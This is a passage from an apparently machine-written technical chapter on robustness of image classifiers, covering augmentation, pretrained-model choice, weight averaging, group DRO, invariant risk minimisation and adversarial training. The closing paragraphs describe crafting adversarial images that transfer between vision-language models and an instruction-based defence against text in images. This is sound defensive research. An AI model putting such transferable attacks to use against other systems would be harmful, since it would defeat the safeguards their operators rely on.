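These findings are compatible if the changes in colour stay within the range that laboratories actually produce. *Whole-Slide Mitosis Detection in H&E Breast Histology Using PHH3 as a Reference* (2018) describes a method for this, which separates each image into its haematoxylin and eosin components, changes the intensity of each by a random amount, and recombines them. The copies look like tissue with more or less of each stain, without unrealistic colours such as green. A large enough change in haematoxylin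 could still hide the difference between healthy and malignant nuclei, so the range needs a limit based on real slides.

#### Left and right in anatomy

Flipping images from left to right is one of the most common augmentations. In a body scan, it makes a left kidney look like a right one, but the kidney is still labeled "left". Developers of software that outlines organs in CT scans often leave flipping out for this reason. However, about 1 person in 10,000 has the organs of the chest and abdomen in mirror-image positions. *Mirror Stress Test of TotalSegmentator and CADS* (Rassekh, 2026) examined how two such programs handle mirrored anatomy.

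Rassekh ran two organ-labelling programs, TotalSegmentator and CADS, on mirrored CT scans, then mirrored the results back and compared them with the results for the original scans. TotalSegmentator processed 180 scans, and CADS processed 120 of those. Rassekh measured agreement with the Dice score, which is twice the overlap of two regions divided by the sum of their sizes, so 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no overlap. For both programs, the average score was about 0 for the spleen and between 0.33 and 0.40 for the liver. In one scan, both programs swapped the labels of the liver and spleen. They had evidently learned to rely heavily on position.

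The kidneys also swapped labels in every scan, but that is correct, because "left kidney" means the kidney on the left side of the body. Developers can keep flipping if they exchange the left and right labels of paired organs in every flipped copy and leave the labels of single organs, such as the spleen, unchanged. The model would then train on mirrored anatomy with correct labels. Rassekh did not test a model trained this way, so it is unknown how well this works and whether it would reduce accuracy on ordinary patients.

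Flipping can help even when the diagnosis depends on the side. In *Interpretable polar-flow decomposition for torsional nystagmus lateralization in posterior-canal BPPV*, a model uses videos of eye movements to determine which ear is causing a type of vertigo. Adding flipped videos raised its F1 score from 91.6% to 94.0%. A flipped left-sided case looks like a right-sided one, so the flipped copy needs the opposite label.

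### Choosing augmentations from a requirement

The requirement is a better starting point than a list of popular methods, because it already names the perturbations and their ranges. A team can proceed as follows:

1. For each perturbation in the requirement, find an alteration that imitates it and covers the whole range. The ring camera needs brightness changes that correspond to 700 to 1,300 lux and blur of up to 3 pixels.
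2. Inspect a sample of copies at the extremes of each range, class by class. Narrow the range, correct the label or drop the alteration if the right answer changes.
3. Set aside a family of perturbations that looks unlike all the training alterations, and use it only for testing.
4. Run an ablation, which means training the model with and without each alteration while keeping everything else the same. Train each version several times, because results vary between runs.
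5. Compare the versions on every condition in the requirement, on every class and on the family set aside.
6. Confirm the choice on real, labelled examples from the conditions of use.

The last step is easy to skip when the altered images give good results. *Should I use Synthetic Data for That? (2026)* stresses that a team needs representative labelled data from the target setting to establish whether synthetic data have achieved their purpose. The ring factory can collect such images by dimming its lamps and loosening the camera mount for an afternoon.

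The table shows invented ablation results for the ring camera, averaged over five training runs. The held-out perturbation is oil droplets on the lens, which are not in the requirement. The AugMix version leaves out operations that stretch the image, because they change the length of a scratch.

| Alterations in training | Recall, normal (%) | Recall, 700 lux (%) | Recall, 3-pixel blur (%) | Recall, oil droplets (%) |
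|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0 | 96.3 | 91.0 | 86.0 |
| Brightness | 98.1 | 97.6 | 91.2 | 86.3 |
| Blur | 97.9 | 96.4 | 96.5 | 86.1 |
| Brightness and blur | 98.0 | 97.5 | 96.4 | 86.4 |
| Brightness, blur and AugMix | 97.9 | 97.4 | 96.6 | 90.2 |

The requirement allows a drop of 1 point in dim light and 2 points under blur. Training with brightness changes meets only the first limit and training with blurred images meets only the second, so the model needs both. AugMix makes almost no difference to the conditions in the requirement, but it raises recall under oil droplets by nearly 4 points. This suggests it would also help with other faults that nobody has listed, and the factory has to decide whether that is worth the longer training. Recall under oil droplets is still only 90.2%, below the required minimum of 94%, so the belt should stop when the lens is dirty. The factory must also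 check that the chosen model stays within the 4% limit on rejected good rings.

The family set aside must look different from the alterations used in training, not just have a different name. Motion blur would be a poor choice, because both the blur alteration and AugMix's overlaid copies resemble it. Once the team has used the oil droplets to choose between versions, the droplets no longer provide an independent check. Mintun and colleagues recommend dividing perturbations into training, validation and test sets, as developers do with data. In the factory, the droplets would be used for validation, and a third family, such as stripes from electrical interference, would stay unused until the final test.

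## Choosing training data, a pretrained model and a training objective

Data augmentation can only introduce changes that a program can simulate. A filter can reproduce the blur caused by a loose camera mount, for example, but not the differences between two hospitals' patients. To prepare a model for differences like these, a team has to rely on its choice of training data, pretrained model and training objective. The data and pretrained model usually matter more than the objective, but a special objective can help when the team already knows which group of cases the model gets wrong.

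### Varied data and more data

More data from the same source describe that source more precisely, including its spurious correlations. Suppose hooks are visible in 95% of a hospital's pneumonia images and 5% of its other images. Classifying the images by hooks alone is then right 95% of the time, whether the hospital supplies 1,000 images or 100,000. If classifying them by signs of disease in the lungs is right only 90% of the time, training will favour using the hooks.

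Now suppose that half the images come from a second hospital, where hooks are equally common with and without pneumonia. The hook rule is right 95% of the time at the first hospital and 50% at the second, or 72.5% overall, so the lung signs become the better predictor. The second hospital's images help because they weaken the link between hooks and pneumonia. If that hospital sent only images of pneumonia patients, the look of its scanner's images would become spuriously correlated with the disease. A team should therefore collect examples of every label under every condition it can.

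Experiments support this reasoning, though mostly indirectly. Miller and colleagues found that extra training examples from the same source raised accuracy under shift only about as much as expected from the gain in ordinary accuracy. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) compared 36 image models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. They altered test images with random colour changes, geometric masks and corruptions, among other methods, and used artistic renditions of the same kinds of object. They call these changes attacks, although they did not tailor them to a particular model. The failure rate is the share of images that a model classified correctly before the change but incorrectly after it.

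The failure rate fell by 3.2 percentage points for every tenfold increase in training images and by 13.4 points for every tenfold increase in the number of parameters. However, large models usually have large training sets, so each figure includes some of the other effect. Zimmerli and colleagues therefore fitted both together:

failure rate = 137.67 − 0.46·log₁₀(images) − 12.53·log₁₀(parameters).

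By this formula, going from 1.2 million to 22 billion images without changing the model's size would lower the failure rate by only 2 percentage points. That probably understates the value of data, because the datasets differ in quality as well as size. Among models with the same architecture and general training method, those trained on more data were almost always more robust. The most robust model, the largest version of DINOv2, was trained on 142 million carefully selected images and had a failure rate of 10.3%. Models trained on about 155 times as many images from the web came close to that rate but did not match it.

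Careful selection can thus make up for having far fewer images. But Zimmerli and colleagues did not vary the diversity of the images while keeping their number fixed, and 36 models that differ in many ways are too few to separate the effect of each difference.

### Choosing a pretrained model

Few teams can train on hundreds of millions of images themselves. They usually download a pretrained model, which someone else has trained on a large general dataset, and fine-tune it, which means continuing the training on their own data. Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy: What Matters in Designing Well-Behaved Image Classification Models?*, compared 326 public image models on nine measures:

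- accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images
- robustness to deliberate attacks
- robustness to corruptions
- robustness to images from other domains, such as sketches
- calibration error, the mismatch between a model's confidence and how often it is right
- balance between categories
- reliance on the object instead of the background
- reliance on shape instead of texture
- number of parameters

Each kind of robustness is measured as accuracy on the changed images divided by accuracy on the ordinary ones. The table shows some of the comparisons between matched groups of models. The first number in each cell is for the simpler alternative. ImageNet-21k is a larger version of ImageNet with many more categories. Self-supervised pretraining uses unlabeled images, for example by training a network to predict hidden parts of them.

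| Change | Models compared | Accuracy | Corruption ratio | Other-domain ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional networks: ImageNet to ImageNet-21k | 14 | 0.82 → 0.84 | 0.67 → 0.71 | 0.60 → 0.60 |
| Vision transformers: ImageNet to ImageNet-21k | 16 | 0.81 → 0.84 | 0.69 → 0.75 | 0.61 → 0.69 |
| Supervised training to self-supervised pretraining, then fine-tuning of the whole network | 25 | 0.81 → 0.84 | 0.67 → 0.73 | 0.58 → 0.73 |
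| Supervised training to self-supervised pretraining, then training of the last layer only | 13 | 0.81 → 0.75 | 0.66 → 0.61 | 0.58 → 0.59 |
| Supervised training to a vision-language model | 24 | 0.81 → 0.74 | 0.62 → 0.60 | 0.56 → 1.00 |

Self-supervised pretraining followed by full fine-tuning is the best general choice in this table. It improved accuracy, both ratios and robustness to attacks, although the gain under corruptions was not statistically significant. The five models with the best overall scores all used self-supervised training or semi-supervised training, which combines labelled and unlabelled images. ResNet-50, still a common starting point, ranked 214th. The overall score depends on the weight given to each measure, so a team should use the measures that match its requirement.

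Accuracy alone is a poor guide for choosing a pretrained model. In another of these comparisons, newer training recipes left the accuracy of 19 networks almost unchanged, at 78% to 80%, but their other-domain ratio fell from 0.52 to about 0.3.

#### Vision-language models

A vision-language model learns from images together with text. CLIP, an influential model from 2021, has an image network and a text network, which are trained to produce similar outputs when an image and a caption belong together. To classify a picture, CLIP compares it with a caption for each category, such as "a photo of a lemon", and picks the closest. This is called zero-shot classification, because the model has not been trained on labelled examples of the task.

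In Hesse and colleagues' comparison, the vision-language models reached an average other-domain ratio of 1.00. This is partly because one of the five sets of unusual images covers only 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, and choosing among 200 is easier, but the ordinary models scored 0.56 on the same tests. The vision-language models were less accurate on ordinary images, and their calibration error was almost eight times as high, which is a serious drawback if a fallback depends on the model's confidence.

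Jeon and colleagues found much weaker performance. Seven vision-language models averaged 82% on datasets with simple shapes, faces and clothes, but only 32% on the wildlife, satellite and tumour images from WILDS. A small pretrained network fine-tuned on each task averaged 62%. On the tumour images, both versions of CLIP were right 50% of the time, which is no better than guessing.

The two findings are compatible because Hesse and colleagues measured how much accuracy models keep when familiar objects appear in a new style, while Jeon and colleagues measured accuracy itself on specialised images. Captioned drawings of familiar objects such as dogs and lemons are common on the web, but the captions of specialised images rarely contain the label a hospital needs. A model can be stable across hospitals and still be useless because it fails to recognise tumours at all of them. The wording of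 the prompt also mattered, with one model's accuracy on simple shapes ranging from 49% to 86%. These models date from 2021 to 2024, so the figures do not describe the best current systems, but a team still needs to test a general model on its own images and with its own prompts.

#### Whether the new styles are really new

Sketches are out-of-distribution for a network trained only on photographs, but they may be in-distribution for a model trained on a large part of the web. If they are, a high score on sketches shows that the training data were broad, not that the model can handle styles absent from that data.

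*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) describes a way to measure this effect. The researchers labelled images as natural, renditions or ambiguous, trained a classifier on those labels, and used it to extract a set of natural images and a set of renditions from 200 million web images. Training a CLIP model only on the natural images allows a fair test of how well it handles renditions. Hesse and colleagues cite this work and accept that overlap with the test styles explains some of the advantage of vision-language models. They add that these models also do better than others trained on similarly large datasets. This weakens the idea that dataset size explains the whole advantage, but it doesn't rule out overlap, because two datasets of equal size can contain very different numbers of sketches.

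A pretrained model that has already seen millions of sketches is a good choice if the requirement covers sketches. But if the requirement covers a sensor that came on the market last month, a high score on sketches is weak evidence that the model will handle that sensor's images, and the team needs images from the sensor itself.

### Fine-tuning without losing robustness

Fine-tuning adjusts a pretrained model to a narrower set of data. The loss depends only on the new examples, so it doesn't penalize losing features that are useful elsewhere. If all the new examples are photographs, training can overwrite what the network had learned about drawings without raising the loss.

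Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, measured this loss in CLIP and proposed a simple remedy called WiSE-FT. They keep a copy of the original parameters θ₀, fine-tune the model to get new parameters θ₁, and average the two:

θ = (1 − α)·θ₀ + α·θ₁.

The mixing coefficient α ranges from 0 (the original model) to 1 (the fine-tuned model). If a parameter was 0.2 before fine-tuning and 0.6 after, α = 0.5 sets it to 0.4. The result is a single network, so it takes no more compute to run than either of the other two. The table gives accuracy in percent. ImageNet-A contains photographs that an older network misclassified. The last column averages five shifted test sets, including the three shown.

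| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | Sketches | ImageNet-A | Average under shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP, zero-shot | 76.6 | 70.5 | 60.9 | 77.7 | 73.4 |
| Fine-tuned, last layer only | 85.2 | 75.8 | 58.7 | 76.1 | 72.6 |
| Fine-tuned, whole network | 86.2 | 76.8 | 57.9 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
| Average of original and fully fine-tuned | 86.8 | 79.5 | 64.7 | 79.9 | 76.9 |

Fine-tuning the whole network raised ordinary accuracy by 9.6 points but lowered average accuracy under shift by 4.8. Accuracy rose on ImageNet-V2, which closely resembles the fine-tuning data, and fell on the sketches and ImageNet-A. A team that tested only on new photographs similar to the fine-tuning data would have missed these losses. The averaged model was more accurate than either of the two models used to make it on every test in the table.

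This is surprising because averaging the parameters of two separately trained networks normally produces a network that does no better than chance. It works here because fine-tuning starts from the original model and seems to stay in a region where every point on the straight line between the two models has a low error. The two models also make different mistakes. Wortsman and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning only the last layer, which makes averaging the parameters equivalent to averaging the outputs. The original model was usually more confident on the shifted images and the fine-tuned model on the ordinary images, so the averaged output tended to follow the model that was better on each kind of image.

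Averaging also reduces the risk of choosing bad settings. Models trained with two different learning rates differed by only 0.3 points in accuracy on ImageNet but by up to 8 points under shift, so a team could not tell from ordinary validation data which learning rate was better. Wortsman and colleagues recommend α = 0.5 when nothing is known about the shift. A team with a shifted validation set can try several values of α without further training.

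For averaging to work, the original model must be able to make predictions for the task before fine-tuning, which a network without a suitable last layer cannot do. Those predictions don't have to be accurate. CLIP was less than 30% accurate on the wildlife and satellite images from WILDS, and averaging still gained 6.2 and 3.5 points under distribution shift over ordinary fine-tuning.

Full fine-tuning does not always reduce robustness. In Hesse and colleagues' table, self-supervised models that were fine-tuned in full had a much higher other-domain ratio than those with only the last layer trained. This does not contradict the CLIP results, because the two groups contain different models and a self-supervised model has no zero-shot classifier to damage. But it does mean that a team should measure accuracy under shift before and after fine-tuning instead of assuming a loss.

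Researchers have since applied the idea to text. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on worked solutions makes a language model's answers less varied. Averaging the parameters of an early and a late version restored variety, so at least one of several attempts at a mathematics problem was more often correct. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers also reached higher accuracy with less data when it started from the averaged model. These results suggest that averaging preserves abilities that fine-tuning erodes, but they do not show that it makes language models more robust to distribution shift.

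### An average that hides a failing group

Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), gives every example the same weight, so a group with few examples has little influence on the model.

Suppose a hospital takes 95% of its chest X-rays with fixed scanners and 5% with portable machines. A classifier is 99% accurate on the first kind of image and 60% accurate on the second. Its average accuracy is

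0.95 × 99% + 0.05 × 60% = 97.05%.

In 10,000 cases, the classifier makes 295 errors, and 200 of them are among the 500 patients examined with a portable machine. This is easy to miss in an ordinary test, because a random set of 1,000 images contains only about 50 from portable machines, and the 95% margin of error on their accuracy is about 14 percentage points.

Staff use portable machines for patients who are too ill to move, so perhaps 60% of these patients have the disease. A classifier that has learned to treat the look of a portable image as a sign of disease would label every portable image as diseased. Its accuracy on portable images would be 60%, but it would be wrong for every healthy patient. The team should therefore define groups by label as well as by machine. This gives four groups here, including healthy patients with portable images, for whom accuracy is zero.

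A second classifier is 96% accurate on fixed scanners and 88% accurate on portable machines. Its average is lower, at 95.6%, and it makes 440 errors in 10,000 cases instead of 295, but only 60 of those errors are on images from portable machines. Which classifier is better depends on how much harm each error does and whether the mix of cases will stay the same. If portable machines came to supply more than about 10% of the images, the second classifier would make fewer errors overall.

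Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, found a real case with almost the same numbers. They built a dataset called Waterbirds by pasting photographs of birds onto backgrounds, with most waterbirds on water and most landbirds on land. A network trained in the ordinary way was 97.3% accurate on average but 60.0% accurate in the worst group.

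### Group distributionally robust optimisation

Sagawa and colleagues replace the average loss with the loss of the worst group. Their method, group distributionally robust optimisation or group DRO, looks for the parameters θ that achieve

min_θ max_g E[L(f(x), y) | group g],

where f is the model with parameters θ, L is the loss and E is the average over the training examples in group g. A low value protects against any change in the proportions of the groups, because the average loss over a mixture can never exceed the loss of its worst group. It promises nothing about a group that is missing from the list.

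Training works as follows:

1. Give every group g the same weight q_g, with the weights adding up to 1.
2. Compute the current loss ℓ_g of each group on a small batch of examples.
3. Multiply each q_g by exp(η·ℓ_g), where η is a step size, and rescale the weights so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Adjust the model's parameters, counting each group's loss in proportion to q_g.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with new batches.

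For example, suppose two groups each start with a weight of 0.5 and have losses of 0.1 and 1.1. With a step size of 1, which is far larger than would be used in practice, the weights change to 0.27 and 0.73. Training then emphasizes the second group until its loss is no longer the higher one. This method requires a group label for each training example, but not for the inputs given to the finished model.

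With a large network, group DRO may do no better than ordinary training. Such a network can fit every training example, so the loss is close to zero in all groups and there is no worst group left to improve. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs used here to test recognition of blond hair, both methods reached only 41.1% accuracy in the worst test group, blond men. The remedy is to stop the network from fitting the training data perfectly, either by strongly penalising large parameters or by ending training early. With early stopping, group DRO reached 88.3% in the worst group and 91.8% on average, while ordinary training reached 25.0% and 94.6%.

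Small groups also tend to have a larger gap between training and test performance. Sagawa and colleagues allow for this by adding C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of training examples in the group and C is a constant chosen on validation data. On Waterbirds, this raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

### Balanced sampling and last-layer retraining

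Balanced sampling is simpler. The training algorithm draws examples from every group equally often, or the team discards examples until all groups are the same size. Drawing equally often raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 63.7% to 88.0% in Sagawa and colleagues' comparison, close to group DRO's 91.4%. On MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs that agree, contradict each other or do neither, it lowered worst-group accuracy slightly, from 66.4% to 64.8%. The network trained on the rare examples so often that it memorised them. Discarding examples avoids that repetition but wastes data. The smallest of the four groups in Waterbirds has 56 images, so a balanced subset keeps 224 of 4,795.

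Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) showed in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* that most of the network often needs no correction. They trained a network on Waterbirds images in which the background matched the bird 95% of the time. Its worst-group accuracy was 73.8% on the usual test images but 93.7% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. The network had learned to recognise the birds but gave too much weight to the background.

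They therefore train the network in the ordinary way and then replace its last layer, which turns the features into a prediction. They fit the new layer with logistic regression, a simple statistical method, on a small set of held-out examples with equal numbers from every group. This takes minutes. The table shows worst-group accuracy in percent. Two-round training uses a first network to find difficult examples and gives them more weight when training a second. CivilComments is the WILDS collection of toxic and harmless comments.

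| Method | Data that need group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 74.9 | 46.9 | 65.9 | 55.6 |
| Two-round training | Validation | 86.7 | 81.1 | 72.6 | 69.3 |
| Ordinary training on a balanced subset | Training and validation | 89.1 | 85.6 | 68.9 | – |
| Group DRO | Training and validation | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 | 69.9 |
| Last-layer retraining | Validation | 92.9 | 88.3 | 74.7 | 70.1 |

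Last-layer retraining roughly matches group DRO and needs far fewer group labels, but it lowered average accuracy from 98.1% to 94.2% on Waterbirds and from 95.3% to 91.3% on CelebA. The size of the gains also depends on the baseline. Ordinary training reached 74.9% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds in these experiments and 60.0% in Sagawa and colleagues' first experiment, so tuning it carefully can close a good part of the gap.

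A new last layer can use only the features that the network has already learned. Kirichenko and colleagues joined images of cars and trucks to simpler images of digits that perfectly predicted the label, and the network learned too little about the vehicles for a new last layer to work well. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) reports that on medical data the method can improve results for the worst group, but the model remains susceptible to spurious correlations. A hospital should therefore treat retraining as a first attempt that takes little compute, and check the result on images without the suspected cue.

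### Invariant risk minimisation

Group DRO requires someone to name the spurious attribute. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, needs only data from several environments, such as hospitals, and a record of where each example came from. It looks for features whose relation to the label is the same everywhere. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) defines the goal as a set of features for which one classifier is the best possible in every environment. In the notation of *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021), slightly simplified, the problem is

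min over φ and w of Σₑ Lₑ(w∘φ), such that w minimises Lₑ(w′∘φ) over all classifiers w′, for every environment e.

Here φ turns an input into features, w turns the features into a prediction, and Lₑ is the average loss in environment e. Nobody can solve this directly for a large network. *Conditional entropy minimization principle for learning domain invariant representation features* (2022) gives the practical version, which adds a penalty to the ordinary loss:

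Σₑ [ Lₑ(f) + λ·(dLₑ(t·f)/dt at t = 1)² ].

The number t multiplies all the model's outputs, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose hooks are a strong sign of pneumonia at hospital A and a weak one at hospital B. A model that relies on hooks will be too cautious at A and too confident at B. Larger outputs would reduce the loss at A, and smaller outputs would reduce it at B, so neither derivative is zero and the penalty is positive. If the model relies on lung signs that mean the same thing at both hospitals, t = 1 can minimize the loss at both. The method cannot detect reliance on hooks if they are equally informative at every hospital in the training data.

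A small penalty does not guarantee that the model has found the right features. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) constructs a model that uses only the stable features on almost all training inputs and behaves like an ordinarily trained model on the rest, which are too few to affect the penalty much. In a new environment far from the old ones, nearly every input can be of the kind that was rare in training, and the model then fails as an ordinarily trained model would.

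### The DomainBed comparison

By 2020, researchers had published dozens of methods for domain generalisation, which means training a model on several domains and using it to predict in a new one. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared ordinary training with eight domain generalisation methods under equal conditions, using their own test suite, DomainBed, which includes seven image datasets. For each dataset, they held out one domain at a time and tried 20 random settings per method. They repeated the procedure three times, which required training 45,900 networks.

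The table shows average accuracy in percent across the datasets. The columns differ in the data used to choose among the 20 settings. The selection method in the last column uses labelled examples from the domain that is supposed to be unknown, so it is not a fair way to build a system.

| Method | Validation data from the training domains | One training domain held out at a time | Validation data from the test domain |
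|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 67.0 | 63.8 | 68.9 |
| Best special method in the column | 67.2 | 64.7 | 69.4 |
| IRM | 66.0 | 62.9 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO | 65.5 | 61.8 | 68.4 |

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that no special method beat ordinary training by more than 1 point on average. Ordinary training also beat the best published results on the four datasets where they compared the two. They attribute its strength to a larger network, data augmentation and careful tuning, which earlier papers had not combined in their baselines.

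On Coloured MNIST, IRM's advantage over ordinary training depended on how the settings were chosen. In this dataset, the colour of a handwritten digit is spuriously correlated with its label, and the correlation changes between domains, which is the situation IRM was designed for. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose the settings using data from the test domain, IRM reached 70.2% accuracy and ordinary training 58.5%. When they used data from the training domains instead, the scores were 51.8% and 52.0%. IRM could find a better model, but data from the training domains was not enough to identify it. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore regard a method as incomplete unless it comes with a procedure for choosing its settings.

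"In Search of Lost Domain Generalization" accepts that some special methods might improve on ordinary training with further work. It also questions whether all the datasets are realistic, since anyone who wanted to classify cartoons would collect some cartoons. When DomainBed evaluates group DRO, it treats each training domain as a group and then tests on a new domain, whereas the groups in Waterbirds combine a label with a known spurious attribute and appear again in the test. Group DRO's poor result in DomainBed is therefore evidence against using it to prepare for an unknown hospital, but little evidence about whether it would help with a known failure on portable machines.

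#### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

*Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) describes how, after DomainBed, Teterwak and colleagues further improved the ordinary training baseline with better pretrained parameters and training procedures. Their version, ERM++, showed that the ranking of methods depends on the whole training process as well as the objective. The method that performs best with one network and set of pretrained parameters may therefore not perform best with another.

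Repeating published experiments leads to a similar conclusion. *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (2026) compares ordinary training with IB-ERM, a variant that also limits how much information the features carry. On a set of wildlife photographs, the published scores were 46.1% for ordinary training and 56.4% for IB-ERM. When the same team ran both methods under equal conditions, the scores were 49.0% and 50.3%, so most of IB-ERM's apparent advantage disappeared. On pictures of household and office objects, ordinary training scored higher, with 67.1% against 65.6%.

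Jeon and colleagues also found that changing the training objective helped little. On natural shifts, pretraining raised the accuracy of their small network by 7.7 points. Training the pretrained network with group DRO added another 2.8 points, while training it with IRM lowered accuracy by 3.7 points.

Another doubt concerns the benchmarks. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) reports that the domains in the standard datasets are not clearly separated and that CLIP scores highly on them without training on the task, possibly because its training data included similar images. Such datasets are too easy to show what a special objective adds to a large pretrained model. Researchers are still making this comparison, and *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) cites the DomainBed result as its reason for running a similar test on models that combine several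 kinds of input. For now, a team that expects to deploy at an unknown site should start with a good pretrained model, varied data and well-tuned ordinary training.

### When group labels justify a special objective

A special training objective is worth trying when a test has shown that the model performs unacceptably on a group, that group will appear in use, and the team can identify its members in the data. Images from the portable X-ray machines meet these conditions. The image file usually records the type of machine, so labeling the group takes almost no work, and the hospital will keep using the machines.

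The team should first find out why the classifier does badly on images from portable machines. If the images are so blurred that radiologists disagree about them, reweighting the examples will not restore the missing detail. If the classifier has learned to treat the use of a portable machine as a sign of disease, more images of healthy patients from portable machines would weaken that link directly. Collecting them is often the best remedy because it adds information, while a new objective only changes what the classifier learns from the existing examples.

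If such images are scarce, last-layer retraining is the easiest method to try next. It needs a modest held-out set with images from all four combinations of machine and diagnosis, and a clear improvement shows that the network had already learned useful signs of disease. If there is little improvement, the team can retrain the whole network with balanced sampling or group DRO, which need group labels for all the training data. For a group with about 60% accuracy, the final test needs about 370 images from that group to estimate its accuracy to within 5 percentage points.

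The requirement should set a minimum for each group and another for the average, so that the team cannot raise one by letting the other fall too far. The team should repeat this test after any later change to the training method. For example, adversarial training can make a model rely more on spurious features and harm small groups, although Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, also identify conditions under which it helps them.

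## Defending against adversarial inputs and proving bounds

Varied data, augmentation and careful fine-tuning prepare a model for changes that happen by chance, but not for an attacker who searches for a change that makes it fail. Defences against such attacks usually reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs and require a lot of computing, so a team should first write down a threat model that states who could alter the inputs, by how much, and with what knowledge of the system. The table gives threat models for three invented systems.

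| System | Who could alter the input | What they could change | What they would know | First response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring camera in the factory | Someone with access to the factory's network | The image file | Possibly the whole model | Restrict access. An intruder could simply switch the camera off. |
| Machine that refunds deposits on empty bottles | Any customer | The surface of the bottle | Only the machine's answers | Check the weight and barcode too. Test with stickers and paint. |
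| Filter for banned images on a website | Any user | Every pixel of the file | The filter's answers, and similar public models | Limit repeated attempts. Consider adversarial training. |

An attack is white-box if the attacker knows the model's structure and parameters, and black-box if not. Secrecy gives only limited protection, because inputs designed to fool one model often fool another. *Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment with images that attackers had optimised against Google's Bard models. The images also fooled a version of OpenAI's o1 46% of the time, and 39% when o1 reasoned for longer. A team should therefore test its model under white-box attack even if it plans to keep the parameters secret.

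### Limits on the size of a change

Most research limits the attacker to a change δ below a fixed size ε. With pixel intensities scaled from 0 to 1, the two usual measures are

‖δ‖∞ = maxᵢ |δᵢ| and ‖δ‖₂ = √(Σᵢ δᵢ²).

The norm ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any single value, and ‖δ‖₂ is the Euclidean distance. The common limit for CIFAR-10's small images is ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 8/255, which lets every value change by up to 8 of its 255 steps, or about 3%. A common Euclidean limit is 0.5. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so under this limit an attacker who changes them all equally can move each by only about 2 steps, but one who changes a single value can move it by 127.

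Such small changes do damage because their effects add up. Suppose a simple classifier multiplies each of the 3,072 values by a weight of 0.01 or −0.01 and sums the results. If every value moves by 8/255 in a random direction, most of the changes cancel, and the sum typically shifts by about 0.017. An attacker who matches the sign of each change to the sign of its weight shifts the sum by 0.96, which is 55 times as far.

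The limits are easy to compute but describe real attackers poorly, because they leave out many changes that a person would hardly notice. Moving a photograph sideways by one pixel can change values along every sharp edge by far more than 8 steps. Zimmerli and colleagues cite an experiment in which shifts in hue and saturation cut a network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to below 10%. They also ran their own tests with coloured geometric patterns, which had no size limit. Six people named the objects correctly more than 93% of the time at every strength, while several models got much worse at the faintest setting. Training a model on patterned images helped it with new pattern shapes but not with new colours.

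The limits also allow some changes that they should forbid. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) showed people CIFAR-10 images whose alterations had fooled their best model. Some of these images no longer showed the object named in the label, although every change was within 8/255. The researchers estimate that human accuracy under this attack would level off near 90%.

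### Adversarial training

The main defence is to train on adversarial examples that the training algorithm creates as it goes along. Adversarial training looks for the parameters θ that achieve

min_θ E[ max L(f(x + δ), y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ].

The symbols are those of group DRO, but the maximum runs over all permitted changes to each example instead of over groups. One training step works as follows:

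1. Take a small batch of labelled images and add a slight random change to each.
2. Compute, for every pixel, whether making it brighter or darker would raise the loss.
3. Move all the pixels a little in the direction that raises the loss. If a pixel is now more than ε from its original value, move it back to the limit.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, often ten times.
5. Compute the loss on the altered images with their original labels, and adjust the parameters to reduce it.

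Each repetition takes about as much computing as an ordinary training step, so ten of them multiply the computing needed for training by roughly 11. The search finds a bad change but not necessarily the worst one, so low loss in training does not prove that the model is robust.

TRADES, a widely used variant, keeps the ordinary loss on the unaltered image and penalises the model if its prediction changes. *SORA* (2026) gives its objective as

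min_θ E[ L(f(x), y) + β · max KL(f(x) ‖ f(x + δ)) ],

with β = 6 for CIFAR-10. Suppose the bottle machine gives the right class a probability of 0.9 on the original image and 0.6 on the altered one, with only two classes. The ordinary loss is 0.11 and the divergence is 0.23, which β multiplies to 1.36. Training will therefore mostly work on making the two predictions agree. AugMix uses a similar penalty but applies it to random alterations instead of the worst one that a search can find.

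Adversarial training can harm other kinds of robustness, as it did on Taori and colleagues' video frames. A team should therefore compare calibration, reliance on background and the other measures in Hesse and colleagues' list before and after using it.

McDonald and colleagues found that adversarial training can also make other defences work. They compared three vision-language models that differed mainly in how much adversarial training they had received. Under attack, the models' average scores on four benchmarks of captions and questions about images were 1%, 20% and 62%. In a separate test, the researchers added an instruction to ignore text in the image. The instruction made the most robust model much harder to attack, made little difference to the middle one and did not protect the weakest. A model apparently has to interpret an altered image fairly well before it can follow instructions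 about it.

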